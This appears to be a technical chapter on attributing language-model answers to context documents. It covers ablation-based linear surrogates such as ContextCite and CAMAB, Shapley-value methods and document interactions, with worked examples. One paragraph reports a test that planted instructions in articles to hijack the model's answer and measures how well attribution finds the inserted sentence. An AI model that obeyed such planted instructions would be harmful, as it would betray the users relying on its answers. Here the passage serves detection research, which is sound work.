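With only a few ablations, the lasso's weights for duplicates can be far from their Banzhaf values. Suppose we draw six of the sixteen subsets in the example and get these:

| Documents kept | Log-odds *g* |
|---|---|
| A, B | 2 |
| A, C, D | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| None | −2 |
| A, C | 2 |
| A, B, D | 0 |

By chance, the only subset without a copy of the answer is also the only one without A. A linear model with weights of 4 for A, 0 for B and C, and −2 for D fits all six results perfectly. The lasso with λ = 0.01 gives similar weights of 3.90, 0, 0 and −1.93. These weights make A look like the only source of the answer, although B or C would have supported it equally well. Six different draws could have singled out B instead.

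If every draw either includes both A and B or leaves both out, the data can't separate their effects. Dividing a weight of 2 between them as 2 and 0, or as 1 and 1, gives the same predictions and the same penalty, so the split depends on the software's search procedure. A zero from the lasso is therefore weak evidence that a document had no influence, unless a second batch of ablations gives the same result.

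Running more ablations solves this for three copies but not for many. A random subset leaves out all three copies one time in eight, so 32 ablations will almost certainly include such a case. With six copies, a subset leaves them all out only one time in 64, and there is a 60% chance that none of the 32 ablations does so. All six documents would then look useless, just as they do under leave-one-out. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give repeated information as the case where they expect a linear model to fail. They suggest setting a few ablations aside and checking how well the formula predicts them, but this check would miss the problem if those ablations all contained a copy too.

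### Two ways to measure the quality of scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge a set of scores by how well it predicts the effect of removals, and use two measures. The top-*k* drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when one removes the *k* highest-scored sources together:

top-*k* drop = log *p*(answer | all sources) − log *p*(answer | all sources except the top *k*).

A larger drop means that the scores picked out more influential sources. For *k* = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, which finds the largest single drop by definition.

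In the four-document example, the top-3 drop is 3.3, because removing A, B and C lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.02. Leave-one-out achieves the same drop, since it scores D below the other three. The two methods differ once we add the irrelevant document E. Leave-one-out gives A, B, C and E the same score of 0, so choosing three of them at random selects all three copies only one time in four. Otherwise a copy remains and the drop is zero. The linear model gives E a weight of 0 and each copy a weight of 1, so its top three are always the copies.

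The second measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests all the scores instead of the highest few. One draws new random ablation vectors and, for each vector, adds up the scores of the sources it keeps and measures the probability of the answer. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities. It is 1 if both rank the ablations in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

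A high LDS doesn't guarantee sensible scores for every source. Over all sixteen subsets of the example, the linear weights have an LDS of 0.84. The leave-one-out scores give no credit to any document containing the answer, but still have an LDS of 0.74. This is because they score D correctly, and D explains most of the differences between random subsets, since nearly all those subsets contain a copy of the answer. LDS also slightly favours ContextCite, which fits its weights to random ablations of the same kind.

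### How ContextCite performed

The main evaluation used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA has questions about a whole Wikipedia article, with an average of 166 sentences and a maximum of 872. HotpotQA contexts averaged 42 sentences, and CNN DailyMail, which has news articles to summarise, averaged 32. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations and measured the drop after removing the top 1, 3 or 5 sentences.

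On these measures, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out and scores computed from gradients, text similarity and attention weights. Leave-one-out needs about five times as many runs on TyDi QA. More ablations could improve the results further. In the appendix, the advantage over the other methods also holds for Mistral-7B, two more question-answering datasets and, in a smaller test, Llama-3-70B.

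These are averages, and the fit varies a lot between answers. The appendix plots predicted against measured log-odds for 16 random examples from each of three datasets, with 256 ablations per example. On CNN DailyMail, the rank correlations run from 0.75 to 0.99, with a median of 0.95, and TyDi QA is similar. On Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles, they run from 0.37 to 0.96, with a median of 0.81. In the worst case, the log-odds varied by only about 3, so there was little variation for the formula to predict. That doesn't explain the second-worst case, at 0.47, where they varied by about 35. So even with eight times as many ablations as the minimum, a user can't assume that the linear formula suits a particular answer.

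A test with planted text gives some evidence that doesn't depend on removal effects alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into articles to change the model's answer, then checked whether ContextCite gave the inserted sentence the highest score. It did for 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did for 90% of 20 hand-written attacks and 85% of 22 attacks produced by an optimisation program. Some of the misses aren't clearly errors. In one, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, which was the aim of the planted text, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so the score was probably right. The test is easy, though, because a planted instruction has a large effect and no duplicates.

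### Pruning the context

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. Llama-3-8B answered a question from the full context, ContextCite scored the sentences using 256 ablations, and the model answered again from only the highest-scoring part of the context. For HotpotQA, they kept the full text of any document that contained a top-scoring sentence.

F1 scores an answer by comparing its words with those of a reference answer. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, using the top four sentences raised F1 the most, by 3.1%. Using only the top sentence lowered it by 1.3%, and using the top 16 made no difference. On Natural Questions, the largest gain was 1.3%, from using the top 32 sentences.

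Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The model may draw on the wrong passage, or it may find the right passage and misread it because of the irrelevant text around it. Pruning can correct only the second kind, because the scores identify the sources of the model's original answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Pruning can make the first kind worse, as the four-document example shows. If the system's first answer is right, A, B and C score highest, and answering again from one of them raises the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.88. If the first answer is wrong, D scores highest, and answering again from D alone lowers that probability to 0.02. The two cases are equally common, so pruning to one document would reduce the share of right answers from 50% to 45%. The modest gains on real datasets may be the net result of correcting some errors and reinforcing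 others, and the averages don't show how many there were of each.

### Choosing the removals as one goes

ContextCite draws all its subsets in advance, so it may use many runs on sentences that the first few runs have already shown to be irrelevant. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each subset based on earlier results. They treat the task as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has a limited number of plays on slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying new machines against playing the ones that have paid well.

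CAMAB uses the same kind of linear formula as ContextCite but predicts the answer's average log-probability per token instead of its log-odds. It starts with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 for each sentence's weight. In each round, it draws a random value for every weight from the current distribution, keeps the sentences with positive values, and scores the original answer with only those sentences. It then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, a strategy called linear Thompson sampling. In the first round, every sentence has an even chance of being kept, as in ContextCite. Later subsets mostly keep sentences that seem to help the answer, plus some whose weights are still uncertain. The final scores are the means of the distributions.

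Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB with ContextCite and Kernel SHAP, an estimator of Shapley values, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Besides the top-*k* drop, they generated a new answer without the top *k* sentences and measured its similarity to the original with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context. A lower BERTScore means that the removal changed the answer more. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with the top three sentences removed:

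| Dataset | Method | 20 runs | 40 runs | 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | CAMAB | 0.464 | 0.421 | 0.418 |
| | ContextCite | 0.549 | 0.537 | 0.529 |
| | Kernel SHAP | 0.598 | 0.471 | 0.444 |
| TyDi QA | CAMAB | 0.392 | 0.378 | 0.381 |
| | ContextCite | 0.474 | 0.468 | 0.458 |
| | Kernel SHAP | 0.455 | 0.400 | 0.379 |
| CNN DailyMail | CAMAB | 0.526 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| | ContextCite | 0.544 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
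| | Kernel SHAP | 0.532 | 0.483 | 0.478 |

CAMAB's advantage is largest with 20 runs on the two question-answering datasets, where a few sentences hold the answer. On news summaries, CAMAB does about as well as Kernel SHAP. The top-*k* drops show a similar pattern. With 40 runs on HotpotQA, removing CAMAB's top three sentences lowered the log-probability per token by 0.68, compared with 0.61 for Kernel SHAP, 0.59 for ContextCite and 0.06 for random scores.

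CAMAB's advantage shrinks as the number of runs grows. It hardly improves after 60 runs, and with 100 runs on HotpotQA, Kernel SHAP has the larger drop for the top three sentences (0.704 against 0.693) and the top five (0.747 against 0.730). Pan and colleagues acknowledge that CAMAB can settle on a suboptimal solution, and that the older methods may do better when the number of runs doesn't matter. The comparison with ContextCite is also slightly uneven, because ContextCite fitted log-odds on a local machine, while the other two methods fitted average log-probabilities through an API. The paper gives its sample size as 10,000 examples per dataset in one place and 1,000 in another.

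Pan and colleagues also say that CAMAB captures interactions between sentences, even though its formula is linear. Their evidence is a matrix that tracks the method's uncertainty. In one example, the uncertainties about two sentences on the same plant were correlated (+0.18). But CAMAB computes this matrix from the record of which sentences it kept in each round, and the measured probabilities affect the matrix only by influencing which sentences it keeps next. The matrix may indicate which sentences can replace each other, but the predictions are still sums of separate weights, and a sum can't represent three copies when any one of them is enough.

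### Surrogates for models that return only text

ContextCite and CAMAB both need the probability of the original answer. Rezaee and colleagues' predictor works from a closed model's text alone, so they replace that probability with an energy, a number that a trained network assigns to each pair of prompt and response. The energy should be low if the response plausibly came from that prompt.

The network is trained on two kinds of contrast. The first compares the closed model's response with responses to the same prompt from people or other models, so the network learns the closed model's style. The second compares matching parts of a prompt and response with mismatched parts from other conversations, so the network learns which content belongs together. The second kind proved essential in a test on 500 response sentences, each paired with one prompt sentence that supported it and one that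 only shared its topic. A network trained only on style gave the supporting sentence the lower energy in 57% of cases, barely better than chance. A network trained on both kinds did so in 95%.

A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select prompt sentences for a given response sentence. Training rewards it when the selected sentences have low energy with the response sentence and the unselected ones have high energy. A penalty on the size of the selection keeps it small, much as the lasso keeps most weights at zero.

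To test the interpreter, Rezaee and colleagues had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They generated one new biography from only the selected facts and another from only the remaining ones. The score is how well the first preserves the original sentence minus how well the second does, so higher is better. They measured this in three ways: by whether the new text entails the sentence, by the similarity of their meanings, and by the log-likelihood of the original sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

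| Method | Entailment | Similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME adapted to text-only output | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching strings between facts and sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The interpreter beats random selection on all three measures, but LIME, which removes facts and looks at the new text, does better still. Even simple string matching beats the interpreter on two of the three. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the main measure and attribute the strong results of the other two methods to word overlap, which is reasonable for biographies that repeat the listed facts almost word for word. The score also rewards larger selections, since selecting every fact would preserve the sentence in the first biography and leave no facts for the second. The methods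 could select different numbers of facts, so small differences between their scores mean little.

The interpreter's main advantage is that it needs no further queries once trained, while this version of LIME used up to 1,000 per prompt. Its scores are harder to interpret as influence, because the energy network learns which prompt content tends to go with which response content, and the test with 500 sentences checked whether it recognises logical support. Both are closer to measuring whether a sentence supports the response than whether it contributed to it. If a closed model answered from memory and a prompt sentence happened to agree, the interpreter would have little basis for giving that sentence a low score. The experiments also used questions and lists of facts with about 15 sentences, so they don't show how well the method works with several retrieved documents that all match the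 same question.

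## Sharing credit by Shapley values

In the four-document example, adding all four documents to an empty prompt raises the log-odds of the right answer by 2, from −2 to 0. The leave-one-out scores add up to −2 and the weights of the linear formula add up to 1, whereas Shapley values always add up to the full change. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a coalition among its players. Here the players are the documents, and the payoff of a set of documents is *g*, the log-odds of the answer when the prompt contains only that set.

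For *n* documents, the Shapley value of document *i* is

φ(*i*) = sum over *S* of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*g*(*S* with *i*) − *g*(*S*)],

where *S* runs through every subset of the other documents and |*S*| is the number of documents in it. The second bracket is the effect of adding *i* to *S*. The first is the share of all *n*! orders in which exactly the documents in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore averages the effect of document *i* over every order in which one could add the documents.

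This averaging gives every size of subset the same total weight. With four documents, A can join 0, 1, 2 or 3 others, and each case makes up a quarter of its score:

| Documents already in the prompt | Number of subsets | Average effect of adding A | Average effect of adding D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4/3 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A's Shapley value is the mean of its column, 4/3. The same value can be found without the column, since A adds 4 to the log-odds when it comes before both B and C, which happens in a third of the orders, and adds nothing otherwise. B and C also get 4/3 each and D gets −2, so the four values add up to 2.

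### Comparing the three sets of scores

| Method | A | B | C | D | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | What changes if I remove only this document from the full prompt? |
| Linear formula, all subsets equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | What does this document add to a random selection of the others? |
| Shapley value | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | −2 | 2 | How much of the change from no documents to all of them do we credit to this one? |

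All three methods give D the same value, because its effect on the log-odds is the same in every subset. The methods differ on A, B and C, and the gap between the last two rows grows with the number of copies. With six copies of the answer, each would have a Shapley value of 0.67, and the total would still be 4. In the linear formula, each would have a weight of 0.125, for a total of 0.75, because a random subset of the other five copies is empty only one time in 32.

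The Shapley value avoids this dilution by giving a lot of weight to nearly empty prompts. With ten documents, the effect of adding a document to a prompt that has none gets a tenth of the weight in that document's score, compared with 1/512 when all subsets count equally. These nearly empty prompts are also the least like the model's training data.

Unlike leave-one-out scores, Shapley values can rank the documents differently on different scales, because they average changes that start from different levels. In the example, the ranking stays the same and only the proportions change. With probability as the payoff, A, B and C get 0.23 each and D gets −0.31. These values add up to 0.38, the rise in probability from 0.12 to 0.50.

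### Which axioms matter for an explanation

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the payoff with all documents minus the payoff with none.
- **Symmetry:** two documents that have the same effect on every subset of the others get the same score.
- **Null player:** a document that never changes the payoff scores 0.
- **Additivity:** if a payoff is the sum of two others, each document's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

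Leave-one-out satisfies all of these except efficiency, as does the average over equally weighted subsets. The case for preferring Shapley values therefore depends on efficiency. Someone dividing a fixed budget among publishers needs it. It is useful but less important for explaining an answer, where it ensures that the scores sum to the documents' combined effect, and so to zero if the documents together made no difference.

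Symmetry and the null-player axiom are minimum requirements for an explanation, but they don't rule out leave-one-out's main failure, which is giving 0 to a document that affects the payoff in some subsets. The null-player axiom only requires a score of 0 for a document that has no effect. Shapley values avoid this failure if adding a document never lowers the payoff, because a value of 0 then means that the document had no effect in any subset. Otherwise, a document's positive and negative effects may cancel, leaving it with a value of 0.

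Additivity helps with long answers. If the payoff is the answer's log-probability, a document's Shapley values for the separate tokens add up to its value for the whole answer. This doesn't hold for log-odds, because an answer's log-odds are not the sum of its tokens' log-odds.

In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) write that the axioms generally fail for retrieved documents because the documents interact. They seem to misread additivity, which concerns adding two payoff functions and doesn't require documents' effects to add up. The Shapley values of A, B and C satisfy all four axioms even though the three documents interact strongly.

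Randomness is a more serious problem. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that the Shapley value assumes a deterministic payoff, while language models usually produce varying output, so the axioms are no longer guaranteed. Scoring a fixed answer largely avoids this because the model's probabilities hardly vary between runs, but the problem remains for methods that generate a new answer for every subset.

### Computing the values

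The direct method is to run every subset:

1. Score the original answer with each of the 2^*n* subsets of documents and store the results.
2. For each document, pair every subset that lacks it with the same subset plus the document, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences for each subset size, then average over the sizes.

The Shapley values of all the documents are computed from the same stored results, so four documents need sixteen runs in total. Each additional document doubles the number of runs, which is why most studies use an approximation.

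Monte Carlo methods sample random orders instead:

1. Draw a random order of the documents and start with an empty prompt.
2. Add the documents one at a time and rescore the answer after each.
3. Credit each document with the change that followed its addition.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

Suppose the first order is B, D, A, C. The log-odds go from −2 to 2, then to 0, and stay there, so B gets 4, D gets −2, and A and C get 0. The credits add up to 2 in every order, so the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly even when the individual scores are far from their true values. A gets 4 in a random order with probability one third, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of its estimated score is 0.67 after 8 orders and 0.19 after 100.

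Pairing each order with its reverse reduces this error. If A comes before both other copies in one order, it comes after both in the reverse, so the two credits average 2. One pair gives a standard error of 0.94 for A, compared with 1.33 for two independent orders. Another variant, truncated Monte Carlo, saves runs by stopping an order early when the remaining documents would make little difference.

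KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gets Shapley values from a linear regression. Like ContextCite, it removes random sets of documents and fits one weight per document, but it doesn't count all subsets equally. A subset of *s* documents gets the regression weight

(*n* − 1) / [(number of subsets of size *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)].

With ten documents, a subset of one or nine documents counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full sets, giving them infinite weight, so the fitted line must match the measured values exactly for both. The fitted weights are exactly the Shapley values if the regression includes every subset, and estimates of them if it includes only a sample of subsets.

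As a result, KernelSHAP's line in the example is exact for the empty prompt and the full one, where ContextCite's was off by 2 and 1, but it does worse in between. With one copy of the answer and no distractor, it predicts log-odds of −0.67 when the true value is 2. Over all sixteen subsets, its mean squared error is 3.33, against 1 for ContextCite's line. Most of the difference comes from forcing the line through the value for the empty prompt. With a free intercept, the error falls to 1.08.

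*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* adds two refinements. It draws subsets in complementary pairs, so a run with only A and B is matched by a run with only C and D. It then fits KernelSHAP to many random samples of the stored results and averages the scores, without running the model again. According to the paper, this makes the estimates significantly more accurate.

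### How well cheaper methods match the exact values

Nematov and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for 200 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each question came with ten documents. Five could contribute to the answer, four were on the same topic but could not contribute, and one was irrelevant. The payoff was the log-probability of the original answer under Qwen 3B, Mistral 7B or Llama 8B. With 100 ablations, KernelSHAP and ContextCite both ranked the documents in almost the same order as the exact values, with correlations above 0.95. Sampling random orders was less accurate with the same number of ablations, and leave-one-out was among the weakest methods.

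ContextCite's result is notable because its weights estimate a different average from Shapley values. The choice between the two averages seems to make little difference to how ordinary retrieved documents are ranked.

In a second test, Nematov and colleagues tried every set of *k* documents to find the one whose removal lowered the answer's log-probability the most. They then measured how much of that set each method's top *k* contained. These are the results for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, with the scores one would expect from random choices in the last row:

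| Method | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ContextCite, 100 samples | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP, 100 samples | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Truncated Monte Carlo, 100 samples | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

At *k* = 5, leave-one-out was only 0.11 better than chance. It uses far fewer runs, but that doesn't fully explain the low score, since ContextCite scored 0.68 with 32 samples. Leave-one-out did better on BioASQ, scoring 0.76 at *k* = 2 and 0.67 at *k* = 5.

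Shapley values miss about a fifth of the most damaging set even when they are computed exactly. Suppose the four-document example also had a document F that raises the log-odds by 1 whichever other documents are present. The most damaging pair to remove must include F, because removing two copies of the answer changes nothing. But F has a Shapley value of 1 and each copy has 4/3, so choosing the two documents with the highest values gives two copies. Exact Shapley values are therefore a standard for dividing credit but only a rough guide to what to remove. In several of the comparisons, choosing documents by ContextCite's approximate scores recovered more of the most damaging set than choosing them by exact Shapley values.

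Nematov and colleagues also wrote 60 sets of documents about fictional subjects, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. In 20 of the sets, two documents duplicated each other. In their printed example, whichever duplicate came first got the higher score, which they call a position bias. But the answer also changed with the order. It used the first document's phrase for how people greet each other, either "touching elbows" or "elbow-touch greeting". Since the payoff is the probability of the exact wording, the higher score may correctly identify the document that the model copied.

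In another 20 sets, the answer needed two documents together. One named the most popular actor on a planet, and the other gave that actor's salary. All the methods scored the salary document much higher, which Nematov and colleagues regard as undervaluing the first document. Symmetry would require equal scores only if the two documents had equal effects in every subset. That is doubtful here because the salary document also names the actor and describes her as one of the highest earners. A model could therefore guess the whole answer from the salary document alone, but couldn't guess the salary from the other document.

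The questions in the remaining sets had two separate parts, each answered by its own document. The methods correctly identified both documents in the printed example, but the example is weak evidence because the model, when asked which two functions a loom performs, answered only that a loom performs two functions.

### When a judge supplies the payoff

The Shapley formula works with any payoff, and some researchers measure the quality of an answer instead of its probability. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, want to pay the people whose writing goes into a summary. They wrote two queries for each of 24 Amazon products and retrieved eight reviews per query. For each query, GPT-4o wrote a summary from every one of the 255 non-empty subsets of reviews and rated each summary's coverage of the relevant information from 0 to 10.

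For a query about the quality of a game controller, the review with the highest Shapley value, 1.83, compared the controller with other versions. The review with the lowest, 0.17, was mostly about shipping and gifts. The eight values add up to 9.0, so by the efficiency property the full summary's rating is 9.0.

Both the writing and the rating are random, and each contributed about half of the variance in the results. To reduce the noise, Ye and Yoganarasimhan rated every summary four times and averaged the ratings.

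Their approximation, Cluster Shapley, uses the text of the documents to save runs:

1. Turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Group the documents so that no two in a group are further apart than a chosen distance.
3. Treat each group as one player and compute exact Shapley values for the groups.
4. Divide each group's value equally among its documents.

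If the method groups A, B and C together and keeps D separate, the group gets 4 and each copy gets 4/3, which is exactly right. But a distractor can resemble the documents it contradicts, for example by giving a different year for the same event. If the method put D in the group too, all four documents would get 0.5, and D would get as much credit as the others despite making the answer worse. A smaller grouping distance makes this less likely but produces more groups, which require more runs.

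Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that Cluster Shapley reached a given accuracy with far fewer evaluations than KernelSHAP or Monte Carlo sampling. KernelSHAP did well in tests by Nematov and colleagues, who used a log-probability as the payoff rather than a noisy rating.

They also tested two simple rules: equal shares for all eight reviews, which differed from the Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and shares in proportion to each review's relevance to the query, which differed by more than 30%. Averages of percentage errors depend heavily on the smallest values, though. For the controller, equal shares would be 1.125 each, with an average error of about 112%, and more than 60% of that error comes from the one review with a Shapley value of 0.17.

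Wording can also distort a judge's scores. *MaxShapley* gives an example with two answers that both identify a writer as a memoirist. In each of ten runs, the judge gave 0.3 to the answer that said she was "definitely" one and 1.0 to the other. The higher-scoring answer came from the same sources plus an irrelevant one, so in that comparison the irrelevant source would get credit for raising the payoff by 0.7. Averaging repeated ratings doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake every time.

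MaxShapley avoids judging whole answers. A language model splits the displayed answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1. The payoff of a set of sources is

*U*(*S*) = sum over key points of (weight of the point) × (highest support from any source in *S*).

A second source that supports a key point equally well adds nothing, so sources that support the same point behave like the duplicates in the four-document example. This makes the exact Shapley values easy to compute. Suppose three sources support a point with scores of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. All three reach 0.3, so they share that part and get 0.1 each. Two of them reach 0.7, so they share the next 0.4 and get 0.2 more each. The best source alone gets the last 0.3. The shares are therefore 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

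The paper tested MaxShapley on 100 questions from HotpotQA, 100 from MuSiQue (another set that needs several facts per question) and 95 from the search dataset MS MARCO. Each question had six sources, and two people labelled which were relevant. If people marked *K* sources as relevant, a method's score is the number of sources in both that set and the method's top *K*, divided by the number in either. With GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley scored 0.88 on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, it agreed with the human labels better than full Shapley values computed from a judge's ratings, even though that judge had seen a reference answer where one was available.

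Agreement with the full Shapley ranking was lower. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.5 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. On MS MARCO it was 0.26 or higher, a range that the paper calls moderate. Because the full Shapley values depend on an unreliable judge, it is hard to tell which ranking was wrong when the two disagreed.

Support scores are also a different kind of evidence from removal effects. MaxShapley never reruns the model that wrote the answer with a source removed. If that model answered "Berlin" from memory, a document naming Berlin as the capital would still get full credit. In the four-document example, when the system gives the right answer, A, B and C would each get a third of the credit. D would get 0 because the method has no negative support. In the terms of Worledge and colleagues, MaxShapley does corroborative attribution,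 with a rule for dividing the credit. Publishers may want to be paid for supporting an answer, but the scores don't show what caused it.

### Scoring tokens with a stand-in predictor

In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) treat every context token as a player. Removing tokens in all combinations would take far too many runs of the language model, so they replace it with a nearest-neighbour predictor. For each context token, the method stores an embedding of the text before it. To explain an answer token, it embeds the text before that token and finds the most similar stored embedding. The payoff of a set of context tokens is 1 if the most similar embedding in the set belongs to a token identical to the answer token, and 0 otherwise.

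Suppose the answer is "The museum reopened in 1996" and the context contains "It reopened in 1996". The text before "1996" is similar in both, so the predictor gets the year right and the context's "1996" receives a high score. Exact Shapley values can be computed quickly for this predictor. By additivity, a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

On 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, Xiao and colleagues compared each method's top five sentences with the passage that the dataset marks as the answer. They scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of selected sentences that were correct with the share of correct sentences that the method selected. TokenShapley scored 0.417, while ContextCite scored 0.412 with 256 ablations and 0.405 with 64. TokenShapley's lead of 0.005 over ContextCite with 256 ablations is too small to establish that either method is better.

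The order reverses, with ContextCite ahead of TokenShapley, when the test measures removal effects. On news summaries written by Llama-3-8B, removing the sentences that TokenShapley picked lowered the log-probability by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 ablations. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 1.33 and 1.48. One would expect this if the predictor mainly finds similar text. TokenShapley's Shapley values are exact for the stand-in predictor, not for the model that wrote the answer.

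### Whether the retriever and the model rely on the same documents

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* uses Shapley values to check whether the documents that the retriever ranks highest are also the ones that affect the answer. A document's credit is the sum of its Shapley values for every token of the original answer. The paper counts a document as relied on if its share of all positive credit is more than 1.5 times an equal share, which is 30% when there are five documents.

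The paper's measure, WARG, takes the average retriever score of the documents the model relied on and subtracts the average score of the rest. It then divides the result by the largest difference possible for that number of relied-on documents. Suppose the retriever scores four documents 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. WARG is 1 if the model relies only on the first and −1 if it relies only on the last. If it relies only on the second, the difference is 0.067 out of a possible 0.2, so WARG is 0.33.

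The tests combined two retrievers with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on 200 questions from PopQA and 100 each from two other datasets. The model often ignored the retriever's top document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some setups, such mismatches among the top three documents occurred on more than 70% of the questions.

A mismatch can occur without a fault in the retriever if the model already knew the answer or several documents contained it. In the four-document example, A, B and C each have a third of the positive credit, but the threshold for four documents is 37.5%. So by this test the model relied on none of them, although together they raise the log-odds of the right answer by 4.

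### Paying for documents and diagnosing answers

Dividing credit equally among duplicates makes sense when credit determines payment. Ye and Yoganarasimhan object that leave-one-out would value both copies of a useful document at zero. With Shapley values, the owners of equivalent documents share the value those documents add, and all the payments sum to the total value.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan also argue that Shapley values discourage copying, because each copy gets less credit as the number of copies grows. But a publisher can still increase its total credit by copying its own document. Suppose two publishers each have one document with the answer and share a credit of 4, so each gets 2. If one of them publishes a second copy and the retriever picks it up, each of the three documents gets 4/3, so that publisher gets 8/3 and the other gets 4/3. Treating each publisher as a single player would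 remove this incentive to copy.

The MaxShapley paper suggests a different payoff for cases where a second source may deserve extra credit for confirming the first. Each further source for a key point adds a fraction λ of what the first source added. With λ = 0.5, three equally good sources would be worth 2 together instead of 1, and each would get 2/3 instead of 1/3. The paper warns that this makes sense only for independent sources, and that retrieved passages are often copies of the same text.

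Equal shares can be misleading for diagnosis. Removing A doesn't change the log-odds, although its Shapley value of 4/3 suggests that removing it would lower them. Three unrelated documents that each raise the log-odds by 4/3 in every subset would have the same Shapley values as the duplicates A, B and C, but removing any one of them would lower the log-odds. An engineer who wants to correct a wrong answer needs to know which situation applies, and can't tell from the Shapley values.

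A defender of Shapley values can reply that leave-one-out misleads in the other direction, because it scores all three documents zero and so doesn't show which text the answer depends on. The Shapley values at least identify the right three documents, and removing all three together has a large effect.

This reply justifies using Shapley values to decide which documents to inspect, but not to predict the effect of removing one. The runs used to compute the Shapley values can also give a document's average effect for each number of documents already in the prompt. The effect when the document is added last is its leave-one-out score. For A, the average effects are 4, 4/3, 0 and 0 with zero, one, two and three documents already in the prompt, while for one of the unrelated documents they would be 4/3 every time. Both documents have a Shapley value of 4/3, but A's effect falls to zero, which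 shows that the other documents can replace it.

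## When documents duplicate or depend on each other

A's average effects show that other documents can replace it, but not which ones. To find out, one can measure the interaction between A and each of the others. The interaction of two documents is the effect of adding both minus the sum of the effects of adding each alone. If *S* is the set of documents already in the prompt, the interaction of A and B is

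*I*(A, B) = *g*(*S* with A and B) − *g*(*S* with A) − *g*(*S* with B) + *g*(*S*),

so each measurement takes four runs.

If the prompt starts empty, adding either A or B alone raises the log-odds by 4, and adding both also raises them by only 4. The interaction between A and B is therefore 4 − (4 + 4) = −4. If C is already in the prompt, adding A, B or both changes nothing, so the interaction is 0. A single number for the pair has to be an average over different prompts. Weighting every subset of C and D equally gives an average of −2.

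*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, averages the same difference over sets of other inputs, with small and large sets equally represented. It interprets a positive average as a sign that the two inputs complement each other. A negative average may mean that they are redundant or that one suppresses the other.

The choice of *S* matters because the obvious test, removing pairs from the full prompt, can miss interactions. In the four-document example, it gives an interaction of 0 for all six pairs, since at least one copy of the answer always remains. The interaction between A and B appears only in prompts without C.

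Interactions also depend on the scale. A and D don't interact in log-odds, because D lowers the log-odds by 2 with or without A. In an otherwise empty prompt, their interaction is 0.50 − 0.88 − 0.02 + 0.12 = −0.28 in probability and +1.3 in log-probability. The same two documents therefore look independent in log-odds, redundant in probability and complementary in log-probability.

### Copies and necessary pairs

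Suppose a new question is who ran a museum when it reopened. Document E gives the year it reopened, and document F lists the directors by year. The log-odds of the right answer are −2 without the documents. Adding either document alone doesn't change them, but adding both raises them by 4, so the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 = +4.

This table compares E and F with two other pairs that also raise the log-odds by 4 in total. Each score applies to both documents in the pair.

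| Pair of documents | Leave-one-out | Linear formula, all subsets equal | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the answer | 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Two unrelated documents that add 2 each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E and F, both needed | 4 | 2 | 2 | +4 |

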